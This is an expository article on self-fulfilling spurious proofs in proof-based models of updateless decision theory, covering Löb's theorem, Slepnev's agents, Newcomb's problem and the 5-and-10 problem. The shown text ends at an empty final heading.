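# Self-fulfilling spurious proofs in updateless decision theory: how an agent that acts on proofs about itself can be misled

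## Agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of proposals about how an agent should choose when other parts of the world contain copies, simulations or predictions of its own reasoning. Several formal models of UDT describe the agent as a computer program that searches for proofs about what follows from its own output, then acts on the proofs it finds. Such a program can find a valid proof that a poor action is the best one available and take that action because of the proof, which makes the proved statement true. This is called a self-fulfilling spurious proof. The standard example is an agent that takes $5 when it could have taken $10.

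### What updateless decision theory asks

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and an input X containing all its memories and observations. The algorithm must produce an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S as a subroutine will receive Y. A program that instead calls a different subroutine S′, which always returns the same value as S, will also run as if it had received Y, even though it never calls S. Dai called effects of this wider kind logical consequences.

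Newcomb's problem is the usual reason for caring about agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that you will take both. You choose after the predictor has finished, so your choice can't change what the boxes contain. Whether or not the opaque box is empty, taking both brings $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both tend to leave with $1,000.

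Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent and defends taking both, though it grants that almost everyone who does so ends up poorer. UDT recommends taking one box. The predictor's reasoning is related to the agent's algorithm roughly as S′ is to S, so if the algorithm outputs "one box", the predictor has filled the opaque box.

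An updateless agent chooses how it will respond to every possible observation before it sees any. In the formal description in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best one, and then applies it to the input it receives. In Dai's example, a predictor asks you for $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and gives you $10,000 if the coin lands tails and the predictor foresaw that you would pay on heads. If you start with $100 and the predictor is perfect, the policy of paying has an expected balance of $5,050 and the policy of refusing has $100. An updateless agent therefore pays, whereas an agent that first updated on seeing heads would refuse.

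Proof-based models mostly leave observations out. In *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), the agent takes a single action and the universe then returns a utility, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. Dai's algorithm forms beliefs about the consequences of its output through a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but he said that how to build one was an open problem. For this subroutine, proof-based models use a program that proves theorems, which is the obvious candidate, at least for small problems.

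### The agent and its world as two programs

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it on the discussion forum LessWrong, worked out this candidate. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) he described a world with no chance in it at all. An agent program A returns an integer that stands for an action. A world program U calls A and returns a utility. Both are deterministic, and A can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem then takes three lines, if action 1 means taking the opaque box alone and action 2 means taking both:

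    U():
      box1 = 1000
      box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
      return box2 + (box1 if A() = 2, otherwise 0)

A program can construct its own full source code, without an endless regress of copies inside copies, using a trick called quining. The program has two parts. The first stores the text of the second as a string s. The second consists of instructions, one of which builds a new string by writing out "s =", then s in quotation marks, then s again without them. The result matches the program's source code character for character, and the rest of the program can work with it like any other text, including proving theorems about it.

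So A has complete information about itself and about U. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) stressed that U has no parameters. Pasting A's code into U wherever U calls A gives a single program whose output is mathematically fixed. If A returns 1, then "A()=2" is false in the same way that "7 is even" is false. But to choose, an agent has to compare what happens if it returns 1 with what happens if it returns 2, and one of those suppositions is mathematically impossible. A deterministic agent therefore needs a workable meaning for "if I took the other action".

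An agent could compare its actions by substitution, replacing the call to A in U with the constant 1, then with 2, and running each version. This works for the three-line program above but fails in Nesov's variant, where the predictor runs a different program, A2, which computes the same output as A but has different code. The contents of the opaque box then depend on A2(), and the only visible call to A is the one that adds $1,000. Substituting 2 for that call always gives a result $1,000 higher than substituting 1, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This reproduces the two-boxer's argument because substitution misses the link between A and A2, which exists only as a provable fact about their code.

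Slepnev's agent instead looks for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", called action-utility statements. In Newcomb's problem, two of these statements follow from the text of U alone: "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". If the predictor runs A2, the agent must also prove that A2()=A(), and then the same two statements follow. The agent does not need to be told where in the world its decision makes a difference.

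### What "implies" means here

The word "implies" in an action-utility statement is the material conditional of ordinary logic, and it is much weaker than the "if" of everyday speech. "P implies Q" rules out one case only, the case in which P is true and Q is false. For an action-utility statement that leaves two possibilities:

| Does A return a? | "A()=a implies U()=u" |
|---|---|
| Yes | true if U really returns u, otherwise false |
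| No | true, whatever number u is |

Logicians call a conditional with a false antecedent vacuously true. If A takes one box, "A()=2 implies U()=1000" is true, but so are "A()=2 implies U()=7" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000000000". Only the conditional about the action A takes gives information about U.

Truth is therefore a poor test of an agent's beliefs about its options. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example in which U returns 1000 if A returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent believes "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5", so it takes action 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have earned. Yet both beliefs are true, the first because A did not return 1 and the second because U did return 5. The commenter had in mind an agent that assigns probabilities to such statements, but the arithmetic is the same. Slepnev replied that the distinction between truth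 and provability might be "the heart of decision theory".

The hope behind his model is that proof is a stricter test than truth. A statement about action 2 may be vacuously true, but to prove it on those grounds the agent would first have to prove that A does not return 2. Nesov argued that an agent normally cannot do this. Most of the implications it proves have false premises, but it cannot tell which ones, so the consequences of each action look to it like a consistent possible world. Whether this holds depends on what a program can prove about its own output, which is more than one might expect.

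### Proof, truth and Peano arithmetic

The usual setting for these questions is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it mechanically. Formulas, proofs and programs can be coded as numbers, which lets PA also express statements such as "program A returns 1" or "the number p codes a proof of the formula P". The notation □P means "P is provable in PA", or in other words, that some number codes a proof of P.

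PA is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the whole numbers. A sound system is always consistent, since contradictions are false, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so adding this false axiom produces no contradiction. PA also does not prove every truth. Gödel built a sentence equivalent to the statement that PA cannot prove it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that one can see from outside PA that this sentence is true, although PA does not prove it.

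Three facts about □ do most of the work in what follows:

- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P. (A proof is a finite object, and PA can verify it.)
- PA proves that if "P implies Q" and P are both provable, then Q is provable. (Put one proof after the other and add a line.)
- PA proves that □P implies □□P. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem inside PA.

PA does not prove "□P implies P" for every P, so this cannot be added as a fourth. The implication is always true, because PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. But this argument relies on reasoning about PA from outside, which PA cannot in general reproduce.

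### Löb's theorem

How far PA falls short of trusting its own proofs was settled by accident, through a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had considered a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability: is it provable, or can PA not decide it? Nothing obvious forces an answer. If the sentence is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false, and either way there is no contradiction. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is provable, and a referee suggested the more general form in which people now know the result:

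*If PA proves "□P implies P", then PA proves P.*

So PA proves "□P implies P" (if P is provable in PA, then P is true) only for those P that it can prove anyway. The proof starts by assuming that PA proves "□P implies P".

1. Construct a sentence L such that PA proves "L is equivalent to: □L implies P". A standard result, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that there is such a sentence. It does for formulas what quining does for programs.
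2. Suppose for a moment that L is provable. Then "□L implies P" is provable, because L is equivalent to it. But □L is provable too, since PA can verify a proof of L. Put the two proofs together and you have a proof of P. This reasoning uses nothing beyond the three facts about □, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves "□L implies □P".
3. By assumption PA proves "□P implies P". Chaining the two implications, PA proves "□L implies P".
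4. But "□L implies P" is equivalent to L, by construction. So PA proves L.
5. Since PA proves L, it proves □L.
6. PA now has both □L and "□L implies P", and therefore proves P.

Löb's paper includes a version in ordinary language. Take any sentence A, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. That is what B states, so B is true, and hence A is too. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* runs the same argument with "I am Santa Claus" as A. In English the argument seems to prove everything, but it doesn't in PA, because provability replaces truth and step 3 can go from "□P" to "P" only when PA can prove "□P implies P" for that particular P.

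When P is a contradiction, "if PA proves P, then P is true" means that PA proves no contradiction. The theorem then becomes Gödel's result about consistency, that if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves a contradiction.

This is a limitation for arithmetic, but it is closer to an opportunity for programs that act on proofs, because a programmer can write the needed implication into the code. If a program does X whenever it finds a proof that it does X, then PA can prove from the source code that "if there is a proof that the program does X, it does X".

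### A program that proves its own output

Slepnev posed this as a puzzle on LessWrong in *AI cooperation in practice*, and put his solution on a wiki page under his user name, Cousin it. The program has no utilities and no world to act on. It knows its own source code and does the following:

    A():
      if some proof of length at most nmax proves "A() = 1", return 1
      if some proof of length at most nmax proves "A() = 2", return 2
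      if some proof of length at most nmax proves "A() = 3", return 3
      otherwise return 0

A proof about a program can rely on a few lines of its text, without running the program. Several commenters expected this program to return 0. One argued that to return 1, it must first determine whether it returns 1, which requires determining the same thing again, and so on until the search runs out. That argument would be right if the program determined its output by running itself.

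Let P be the statement "A()=1". If we ignore the length limit, the first line of the code guarantees that the program returns 1 if P has a proof. This is provable in PA from the code, so PA proves "□P implies P", and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The search finds the proof and the program returns 1. In this simplest form of self-fulfilling proof, P is true because the program found a proof of it, and the proof exists because the program would act on one.

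The real program limits proof length, but the form of Löb's theorem above does not mention length. The code supports only "if P has a proof of length at most nmax, then P". Slepnev's solution reworks the proof of Löb's theorem in twelve steps, attaching a length limit to every "provable". In outline, it starts with a sentence, which he named "box", equivalent to "if box has a proof of length at most n1, then A()=1". If box has a proof that short, PA can verify that proof and combine the pieces into a proof of "A()=1", though each step adds length. If the total stays below nmax, the program's search will find the proof and the program will return 1. So PA has shown that if box has a proof of length at most n1, then A()=1. This statement is equivalent to box, so PA has proved box. If this proof of box is itself no longer than n1, PA can verify that too, and "A()=1" follows.

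The limit n1 must therefore be larger than the length of the proof of box, and nmax must exceed n1 by enough to cover the extra lengths. One commenter asked whether both conditions can hold, since box mentions n1 and the proof mentions nmax, so raising the limits makes the proof longer. Slepnev admitted he had only a rough argument, but it is a reasonable one: the length of the proof grows with the number of symbols needed to write the limits, not with their size. In the puzzle, nmax is 3^^^^3, which is far too large to write out in digits but takes only six characters in this notation. Even a number written out in full has only about as many digits as its logarithm.

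If nmax is too small, the program returns 0 instead of 1. Suppose nmax is 20 and no proof of any of the three statements fits in 20 symbols. Then every search fails and the program returns 0. PA can prove that it returns 0 by tracing the run step by step, so if PA is consistent, "A()=1" has no proof of any length. Two copies of the program that differ only in nmax thus give different outputs, and each output agrees with what is provable about that copy. This is Henkin's question with a length limit added. The size of nmax determines the answer; checking for coherence cannot, because 0 and 1 are both coherent.

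Slepnev guessed that the proof would be about 10,000 symbols long, so a brute-force search would have to cover roughly 2^10,000 candidates. Another commenter put the feasible limit at around 50 for a home computer, 100 for a worldwide distributed effort and 500 for a computer the size of the universe. The result is therefore about idealised programs. Its first version was a sketch, and Slepnev said he had been studying the subject for four days. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Andrew Critch recalled that people kept telling him agents with length limits would behave in this way, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. He worked through the claim and found that it holds. The careful version of the theorem needs two length limits, one on the proofs that the agent examines and one on the proof that the agent would act on them.

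The program returns 1 rather than 2 because it looks for a proof of "A()=1" first. One reader asked whether a second sentence, built like box but about the output 2, would prove "A()=2" just as well. It would not, because Löb's argument for 2 requires PA to prove "if there is a short proof that A()=2, then A()=2". The code does not guarantee this, since the program returns 1 without reaching the second line if it finds a proof of "A()=1". If the first two lines are swapped, the program returns 2 (for a large enough nmax).

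Slepnev's last step relies on the soundness of PA. PA proves that the program returns 1, and PA proves only truths, so the program returns 1. If the whole derivation fits within nmax, this appeal to soundness is unnecessary, because the search will find the derivation and the first line of the code will return 1. A faulty proof checker that accepted a bogus proof of "A()=1" would also make the program return 1, so the bogus proof's conclusion would be true.

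A self-fulfilling proof need not be harmful. Slepnev's interest in the puzzle came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each do better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. He considered two programs that can read each other's source code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both will give the same output, and defects otherwise. The same argument shows that both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they use different proof systems, provided both systems are strong enough. Against an opponent that always defects, such a program finds no proof and defects too.

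## The agent that examines every proof up to a fixed length

Slepnev's agent of 2010 chooses by brute force. As *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes it, the agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length N, lists the action-utility statements it finds, and returns the action with the highest utility on the list. With 1 and 2 as the available actions, the program comes to roughly this:

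    A():
      list = empty
      for every proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "A()=a implies U()=u", with a = 1 or 2 and u any number:
          add (a, u) to list
      return the a that stands next to the highest u on list

In Newcomb's problem the natural proofs are short. If A()=1, the test "A()=2" fails in both places where U uses it, so the opaque box contains 1,000,000, the transparent box adds nothing, and U returns 1,000,000. If A()=2, the opaque box is empty, the transparent box adds 1,000, and U returns 1,000. Neither proof uses the code of A. If N is large enough, the list contains (1, 1000000) and (2, 1000), and the agent takes one box unless the list also contains a pair (2, u) with u greater than 1,000,000.

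If the agent takes one box, PA can prove the vacuously true statement "A()=2 implies U()=1000000000". As Nesov (2012) pointed out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, A is a program that halts, so PA can trace its run step by step and prove what it returns. That gives a proof of "A()≠2", and a few more lines turn it into a proof that action 2 brings a billion, or any other number. An agent that found such a proof would take both boxes.

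### Why the highest number is safe to act on

Let v be the highest utility on the list, and a the action paired with it. The agent returns a, so "A()=a" is true. PA is sound, so "A()=a implies U()=v" is also true, and U returns v, whatever else is on the list. In Newcomb's problem the list contains 1,000,000, so v is at least that much. U returns that much only if A returns 1, so the agent takes one box.

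*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post, uses this argument for a variant of the agent that looks for proofs of lower bounds, "A()=a implies U() is at least u". The variant is for real-valued utilities, since no program can always tell which of two real numbers is larger. The argument still works because the agent receives at least the highest lower bound it has proved.

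Slepnev argues that if PA is consistent, no short proof of "A()≠2" exists. Suppose the agent found one. Slightly longer proofs would then give action 2 any utility, including one higher than everything else on the list. The agent would find those proofs and return 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. By tracing this run, PA could also prove "A()=2", which contradicts "A()≠2". In Slepnev's words, this "would prove the Peano axioms inconsistent or something".

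A commenter concluded that the agent finds only one utility for each action. Nesov later worked out the proof lengths for an agent with an extra rule about actions it provably does not take, and most of his calculation applies here. Suppose the agent has proofs of "A()=2 implies U()=1000" and "A()=2 implies U()=2000", each of length at most L. Together they show that A()=2 implies 1000=2000, so A()≠2. This combined proof is only a few steps longer than 2L, and a few more steps prove that action 2 yields a utility of a billion. If all of this fits within N, the agent returns 2, and PA has proved the false statement A()≠2. So with N comfortably above 2L, no such pair of proofs exists.

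Both arguments require the agent to search exhaustively and choose by the highest value, but only Slepnev's also requires N to be large enough to include the longer proofs. Otherwise, a proof of "A()≠2" could fit just under N while the longer proofs that use it do not. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* allowed for this case, saying that the agent can't prove its own action "except possibly at the maximum proof length". In Newcomb's problem such a proof does no harm, because it could at most add a few low values for action 2, which the agent ignores.

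The guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. If the agent finds "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000", and these are the highest values for each action, it will take action 2 and receive 1,000. The first commenter on Slepnev's post observed that the argument does not show that the agent would have received 5 by returning 1. But he doubted that anyone could construct a world where the agent intuitively fails to optimise, unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long.

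### Why the agent cannot prove what it will do

A short argument shows that the agent takes one box. The agent can read its own code, and its bound may be enormous, so one reader of Slepnev's post wondered why the agent doesn't find the same argument, conclude that A()≠2, and then prove that action 2 brings a billion.

The reader later worked out that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. From the code of A, PA can prove that if (1, 1000000) is the highest entry on the list, the agent returns 1. But to use this, it must also prove that the list contains nothing higher, and an inconsistent system would prove something higher. For a particular N, a proof in PA can establish this by checking every proof up to length N. That amounts to tracing the agent's run, and the resulting proof is far longer than N. An outside observer who accepts that PA is consistent can skip the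 check and predict the action in a few lines.

Slepnev had made the same point in an exchange about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter hoped to show by Löb's theorem that two agents of this kind would cooperate even if their payoffs differed slightly. His proof relied on the inference that an agent will cooperate if it has proved that cooperation brings it 5 and defection only 2. Slepnev replied that the agent can't make this inference, because it would have to rule out proofs of higher outcomes, which would mean "assuming the consistency of its own proof checker, which is a no go". The commenter agreed. The agent can't prove that its system is consistent, and if the system were inconsistent, the agent might also find a proof of "if I defect, I get 42".

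The agent differs in this respect from the program in the earlier puzzle, which proves its own output. That program acts as soon as a certain proof exists, and Löb's theorem is well suited to statements about what is provable. The utility maximiser acts on the best proof it finds, so predicting its action also requires a statement about what is not provable. Two identical agents playing a symmetric game cooperate, because each can prove that the other does the same as itself. But Slepnev thought that making the payoffs even slightly unequal "breaks everything", because each agent then has to reason about the other's choice and has no more success predicting it than predicting its own.

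Another commenter tried to give the agent the missing knowledge through the axiom that if action a implies utility u, action b implies utility w, and u is greater than w, then the agent does not take b. In Newcomb's problem, this yields A()≠2, and hence A()=1. But A()≠2 also yields "A()=2 implies U()=1000000000". Together with "A()=1 implies U()=1000000", the axiom then yields A()≠1, a contradiction. The axiom fails because it refers to which implications are true, whereas the agent's code refers only to which ones have proofs of length at most N. Someone replying in the same thread concluded that the rule for turning arguments into actions shouldn't be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments.

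### What the length bound does

The bound guarantees that the agent returns something. One commenter worried about a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent, where each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. Slepnev answered that the agent never runs itself or the world. It only checks proofs, of which there are finitely many up to length N. Without the bound, there is always another proof to check, so the agent never knows the highest utility and never acts.

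The bound also determines whether the agent can compare all its actions. Suppose the natural proof for one-boxing took 50,000 symbols, the one for two-boxing took 500, and N were 10,000. The agent might then find only "A()=2 implies U()=1000", take both boxes and receive 1,000. This proof is not spurious, since the agent does receive the amount it proved. It misses the better action because the proof for one-boxing is longer than N. If N were even smaller, the agent might find no statement linking an action to a utility. Slepnev suggested that it could then return a random action, or zero.

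A commenter proposed a more ambitious remedy for missing proofs. The agent would look for statements of the form "X and A()=a imply U()=u", where X is an unproved assumption, and give less weight to utilities that depend on longer assumptions. Slepnev noticed that X could be "false", which is short and implies every utility. The commenter conceded that this broke the calculation.

Finally, the bound keeps the agent from finding out too early what it will do. PA proves the agent's actual choice sooner or later, so an agent of this kind can at best act before it reaches such a proof. In Slepnev's model, the proof by tracing is always longer than N, because it has to record a search through all proofs up to length N. Raising N therefore takes more computing time, which the model treats as free, but doesn't weaken the protection. The only weakness is the edge case described above, where a proof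 of "A()≠2" fits within the bound but the proofs of its consequences don't.

N is written into the code of A, so raising N may change the natural proofs that refer to this code. A commenter made this objection to Nesov's arithmetic, which assumes that one can fix L first and then choose a sufficiently large N. Nesov agreed that L could depend on N in some problems, and said that one needs an upper bound on L that still holds after N is raised. The problem doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs there don't refer to the code of A.

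### The "magic constant"

By December 2011 Slepnev was dissatisfied with the bound. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he called it a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the world program alone. To choose N for Newcomb's problem, a programmer looks at U, sees that the natural proofs are short, and picks a number well above their length. This relies on the programmer's foreknowledge of the world, but Slepnev's goal in 2010 was to write an agent that does well in many worlds without such foreknowledge.

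No general formula can give an N that is always large enough. If a program could take any statement and compute a length within which its proof must appear, if it has one, then a finite search would decide what PA can prove, and logicians have shown that no program can decide this. One can still make N extremely large, which is a good answer for any particular toy problem. But whatever N one picks, some worlds will have natural proofs longer than N. The objection is therefore strongest if the model is supposed to define the best action, because with a fixed bound it defines only the best action that one can establish in N symbols.

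An obvious way to get rid of the constant is to let the agent search without a limit and act once it has one statement about each action. The protection then disappears. Nesov's example is an agent whose proof search happens to produce these two statements before any others:

1. "A()=1 implies U()=0"
2. "A()=2 implies U()=1000"

The agent stops, takes both boxes and receives 1,000. Both statements are true, the first vacuously. The agent never reaches the natural proof that one-boxing brings 1,000,000. PA is sound, and the search would eventually have produced every theorem.

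In the same world, the exhaustive agent, with N large enough to cover the natural proofs, finds a proof that returning 1 yields 1,000,000. It returns 1, which makes "A()=1 implies U()=0" false. Since PA is sound, the agent can't have proved that statement. The text of U outside A is the same in both cases, so whether the misleading statement is a theorem depends on when the agent stops searching.

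A more careful stopping rule has the same problem. In the comments on the post about real utilities, someone suggested that the agent should prove upper and lower limits for the utility of each action, and act when the two ranges no longer overlap. The post's author had already considered and rejected this idea. If PA quickly proves "A()≠1", the agent can assign one-boxing the range from 0 to 0 and two-boxing the range from 1,000 to 1,000. The ranges don't overlap, so the agent takes both boxes, which makes "A()≠1" true. The commenter replied that a separate rule for actions the agent provably does not take would block this. Slepnev and Nesov had used such a rule in the 2011 model.

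Slepnev said that nobody could state exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one, which is an obstacle to the simpler approach of having the agent discard the bad statements. A commenter suggested calling "P implies Q" silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that others had proposed this on a decision theory mailing list, and that he could defeat it by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the details of the order in which the agent enumerates proofs, and in 2011 he said they had "no idea how to talk formally about such things". Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved results about agents that know this order.

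The commenter also suggested trusting any statement whose proof ignores the code of A, as both natural proofs in Newcomb's problem do. Slepnev answered that the agent doesn't receive U already divided into A and everything else. It has to find the copies of itself first, and if the predictor runs Nesov's A2, that means proving something about the code of A.

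## The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten

An agent that stops at its first statement about each action can go wrong in a world much simpler than Newcomb's problem. Put a $5 bill and a $10 bill on a table and let the agent, which wants as much money as possible, take one of them. The world program has two lines:

    U():
      if A() = 5, return 5
      if A() = 10, return 10

This is the 5-and-10 problem. The agent should obviously take the $10, and the natural proofs that $5 brings 5 and $10 brings 10 follow directly from the text of U. But some proof-based agents take the $5 because they have proved that taking the $10 would bring them nothing. Slepnev's exhaustive agent does not take the $5, since its list contains the pair (10, 10).

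### The informal version

The informal argument goes back at least to August 2009, when Gary Drescher commented on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an outline of a close relative of UDT. Drescher's agent can choose among actions worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. It works out that the seventh is worth 7, then considers the sixth, which is worth only 6. It reasons that if it chooses the sixth, the sixth must be worth at least 7, because the agent maximises utility and knows of another action worth 7.

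Drescher argued that the agent has supposed something false, so it must set aside one of its other beliefs to avoid a contradiction. It reaches the absurd conclusion if it sets aside "the sixth action is worth 6", but gets the right value if it sets aside "I maximise utility" instead. Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that his theory handles this automatically. It works out the consequences of an output as if someone had set that output by hand. This cuts the output's links to the calculation behind it, so the agent can't infer anything about why it chose as it did. Drescher agreed that the theory doesn't make the mistake. He had meant the example only to show that one has to specify which facts to hold fixed.

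In the formal version of the problem, a proof-based agent values the $5 correctly but undervalues the $10, even though everything it proves is true. It needs no premise about being a maximiser. The LessWrong wiki's retelling is a poor guide to this error. There the agent reasons that it is a money-optimiser, so if it chooses $5, then $5 must be more than $10, and therefore it should choose $5. This assumes that the agent maximises money, which is false of an agent that takes the $5. It also leads to the false belief that $5 is more than $10, and the same reasoning would equally support taking the $10.

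The wiki has a second version, sometimes called the heavy ghost problem. The agent reasons that $10 is more than $5, so it will never choose $5. "A()=5" is then false and implies any utility, however high, so the agent takes the $5. But a sound proof system can't lead to this outcome, because the agent would have proved "A()≠5" and then made it false. The wiki notes that whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself.

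Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which uses payoffs of 5 and 10, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem for UDT. The name "5-and-10 problem" appears in Fallenstein's short workshop note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), which also links to a comment in the 2009 discussion.

Fallenstein's note explains why spurious proofs can mislead UDT agents but not some other proof-based agents. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves some goal. If the agent then takes the action, the "if" part of what it proved is true, so with a sound proof system it achieves the goal. The same is true of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any utility that reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 7, the agent must prove "A()=5 implies U() is at least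 7" before taking the $5. A sound system can't prove this, because the agent would then take the $5 and make the statement false. A maximiser has to compare actions, so it also needs a statement about an action it won't take. Such a statement is true whatever utility it names, because its "if" part is false.

### The derivation in nine lines

Benson-Tilsen wrote out how an agent might prove that it takes the $5. His agent looks for an action-utility statement about each action. Once it has one for each, it takes the action with the higher stated utility. Every line below is supposed to be a theorem of PA, and the asterisks are his.

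1. A()=5 implies U()=5.
2. □(A()=5 implies U()=5).
3. (∗) A finds the proof of "A()=5 implies U()=5".
4. □(A()=5) implies □(A()=5).
5. □(A()=5) implies □(A()≠10).
6. □(A()=5) implies □(A()=10 implies U()=0).
7. (∗) □(A()=5) implies that A finds the proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0".
8. □(A()=5) implies A()=5.
9. A()=5.

Line 1 comes from the text of U. Line 2 holds because PA can verify its own proofs, and line 3 adds that the agent will find this proof.

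Line 4 is trivial. It introduces the supposition that the agent provably takes the $5, and lines 5 to 8 derive the consequences. The agent returns only one value, so a proof that it returns 5 extends to a proof that it does not return 10 (line 5). Once "A()≠10" is provable, so is every statement that begins with "A()=10 implies", including the one that ends in "U()=0" (line 6). Any number below 5 would work in place of 0. If the agent finds this statement (line 7), it values the $5 at 5 and the $10 at 0, so it takes the $5 (line 8).

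So far PA has proved only that if the agent provably takes the $5, then it takes the $5. This statement has the form "□P implies P", where P is "A()=5", so by Löb's theorem PA also proves P, which is line 9. Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5.

The agent receives $5, as it had proved it would. "A()=10 implies U()=0" is also true, because the agent didn't take the $10. The proof contains no error, so more thought wouldn't reveal one.

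### "Provable" and "found"

The two lines marked with asterisks move from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof". The difference can matter because this agent uses only one statement per action, and several may be available. It would hardly matter for an agent that examined and used every proof.

Line 7 depends on the order in which the agent finds proofs. If "A()=5" is provable, then so is "A()=10 implies U()=0". But "A()=10 implies U()=10" is also provable, because it follows from the text of U whatever the agent does. An agent that proves "A()=10 implies U()=10" first will compare 5 with 10 and take the $10. To get line 7, PA must be able to prove that if "A()=10 implies U()=0" has a proof, the agent finds it before any proof that assigns another value to taking the $10.

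Line 3 has a similar gap. Although "A()=5 implies U()=5" certainly has a proof, the agent must also know that it won't first find a proof of, say, "A()=5 implies U()=0". Someone who trusts PA can rule this out for an agent that takes the $5, since the statement would then be false. That reasoning doesn't work within PA, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

Both lines therefore depend on what the agent knows about its search order. One way to give it this knowledge is to let it submit statements one at a time to a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether a statement is provable. Suppose the agent asks first about utility 5 for the $5 and utility 0 for the $10, and tries other numbers only if the answer is no. The agent's code shows this order. PA can prove that the question about the $5 and utility 5 gets a yes, which gives line 3. It can also prove that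 if "A()=5" is provable, the question about the $10 and utility 0 gets a yes, which gives line 7. The derivation then succeeds, and this agent takes the $5.

This argument can't work for every agent. If we swap the two bills throughout, it runs from "it is provable that I take the $10" to "it is provable that taking the $5 yields 0", then to taking the $10, and Löb's theorem gives "A()=10". If the steps with asterisks were always available, PA would prove both "A()=5" and "A()=10" about the same agent, which is a contradiction. The original derivation requires the agent to reach "A()=5 implies U()=5" before any statement that gives the $5 a different value, and the swapped one requires it to reach "A()=5 implies U()=0" first. No fixed search order does both. Benson-Tilsen then worked out what the agent does for each order of this simple kind.

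### An agent with a default action

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use an agent for which the search order doesn't matter. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define it, the agent has a default:

    A():
      for a long but limited time, look for a proof of
        "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10, and x is greater than y
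      if the search finds one, return 5
      otherwise return 10

If its proof search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the statement "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". If P has a proof that the agent can reach in time, the agent returns 5. The first half of P is then true because U returns 5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't return 10. Ignoring the time limit, PA can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P", so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and a long enough search finds a proof.

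A rival proof can't interfere here, because no proof makes this agent return 10. If it found a different pair with x greater than y, it would still return 5. (Soundness rules out the other pairs anyway, because they all give the $5 a value of 10, and the agent would refute them by taking it.) So if the spurious proof exists, the agent will find it, provided the search runs long enough. With a very short search the agent finds nothing and takes the $10, so in this problem more computing power costs it $5.

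The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces this agent further to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This is correct if we ignore the time limit. A proof of "A()=5" extends to a proof of P by the vacuous argument, and a proof of P extends to a proof of "A()=5", because PA can prove from the code what the agent does when it finds a proof of P. So although its code refers to utilities, the agent is close to Slepnev's puzzle program, which returned 1 because it looked for a proof that it would.

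Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". The two bills are symmetrical in the world program but not in the agent, which takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. They then consider an agent that looks for any proof about the outcomes of its actions and takes the better action. Its choice depends on the search order. If it examines short proofs first, it takes the $10 in this world, because the natural proofs are so easy. They warn that this can change when the world program is harder to predict.

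### Is the agent rigged?

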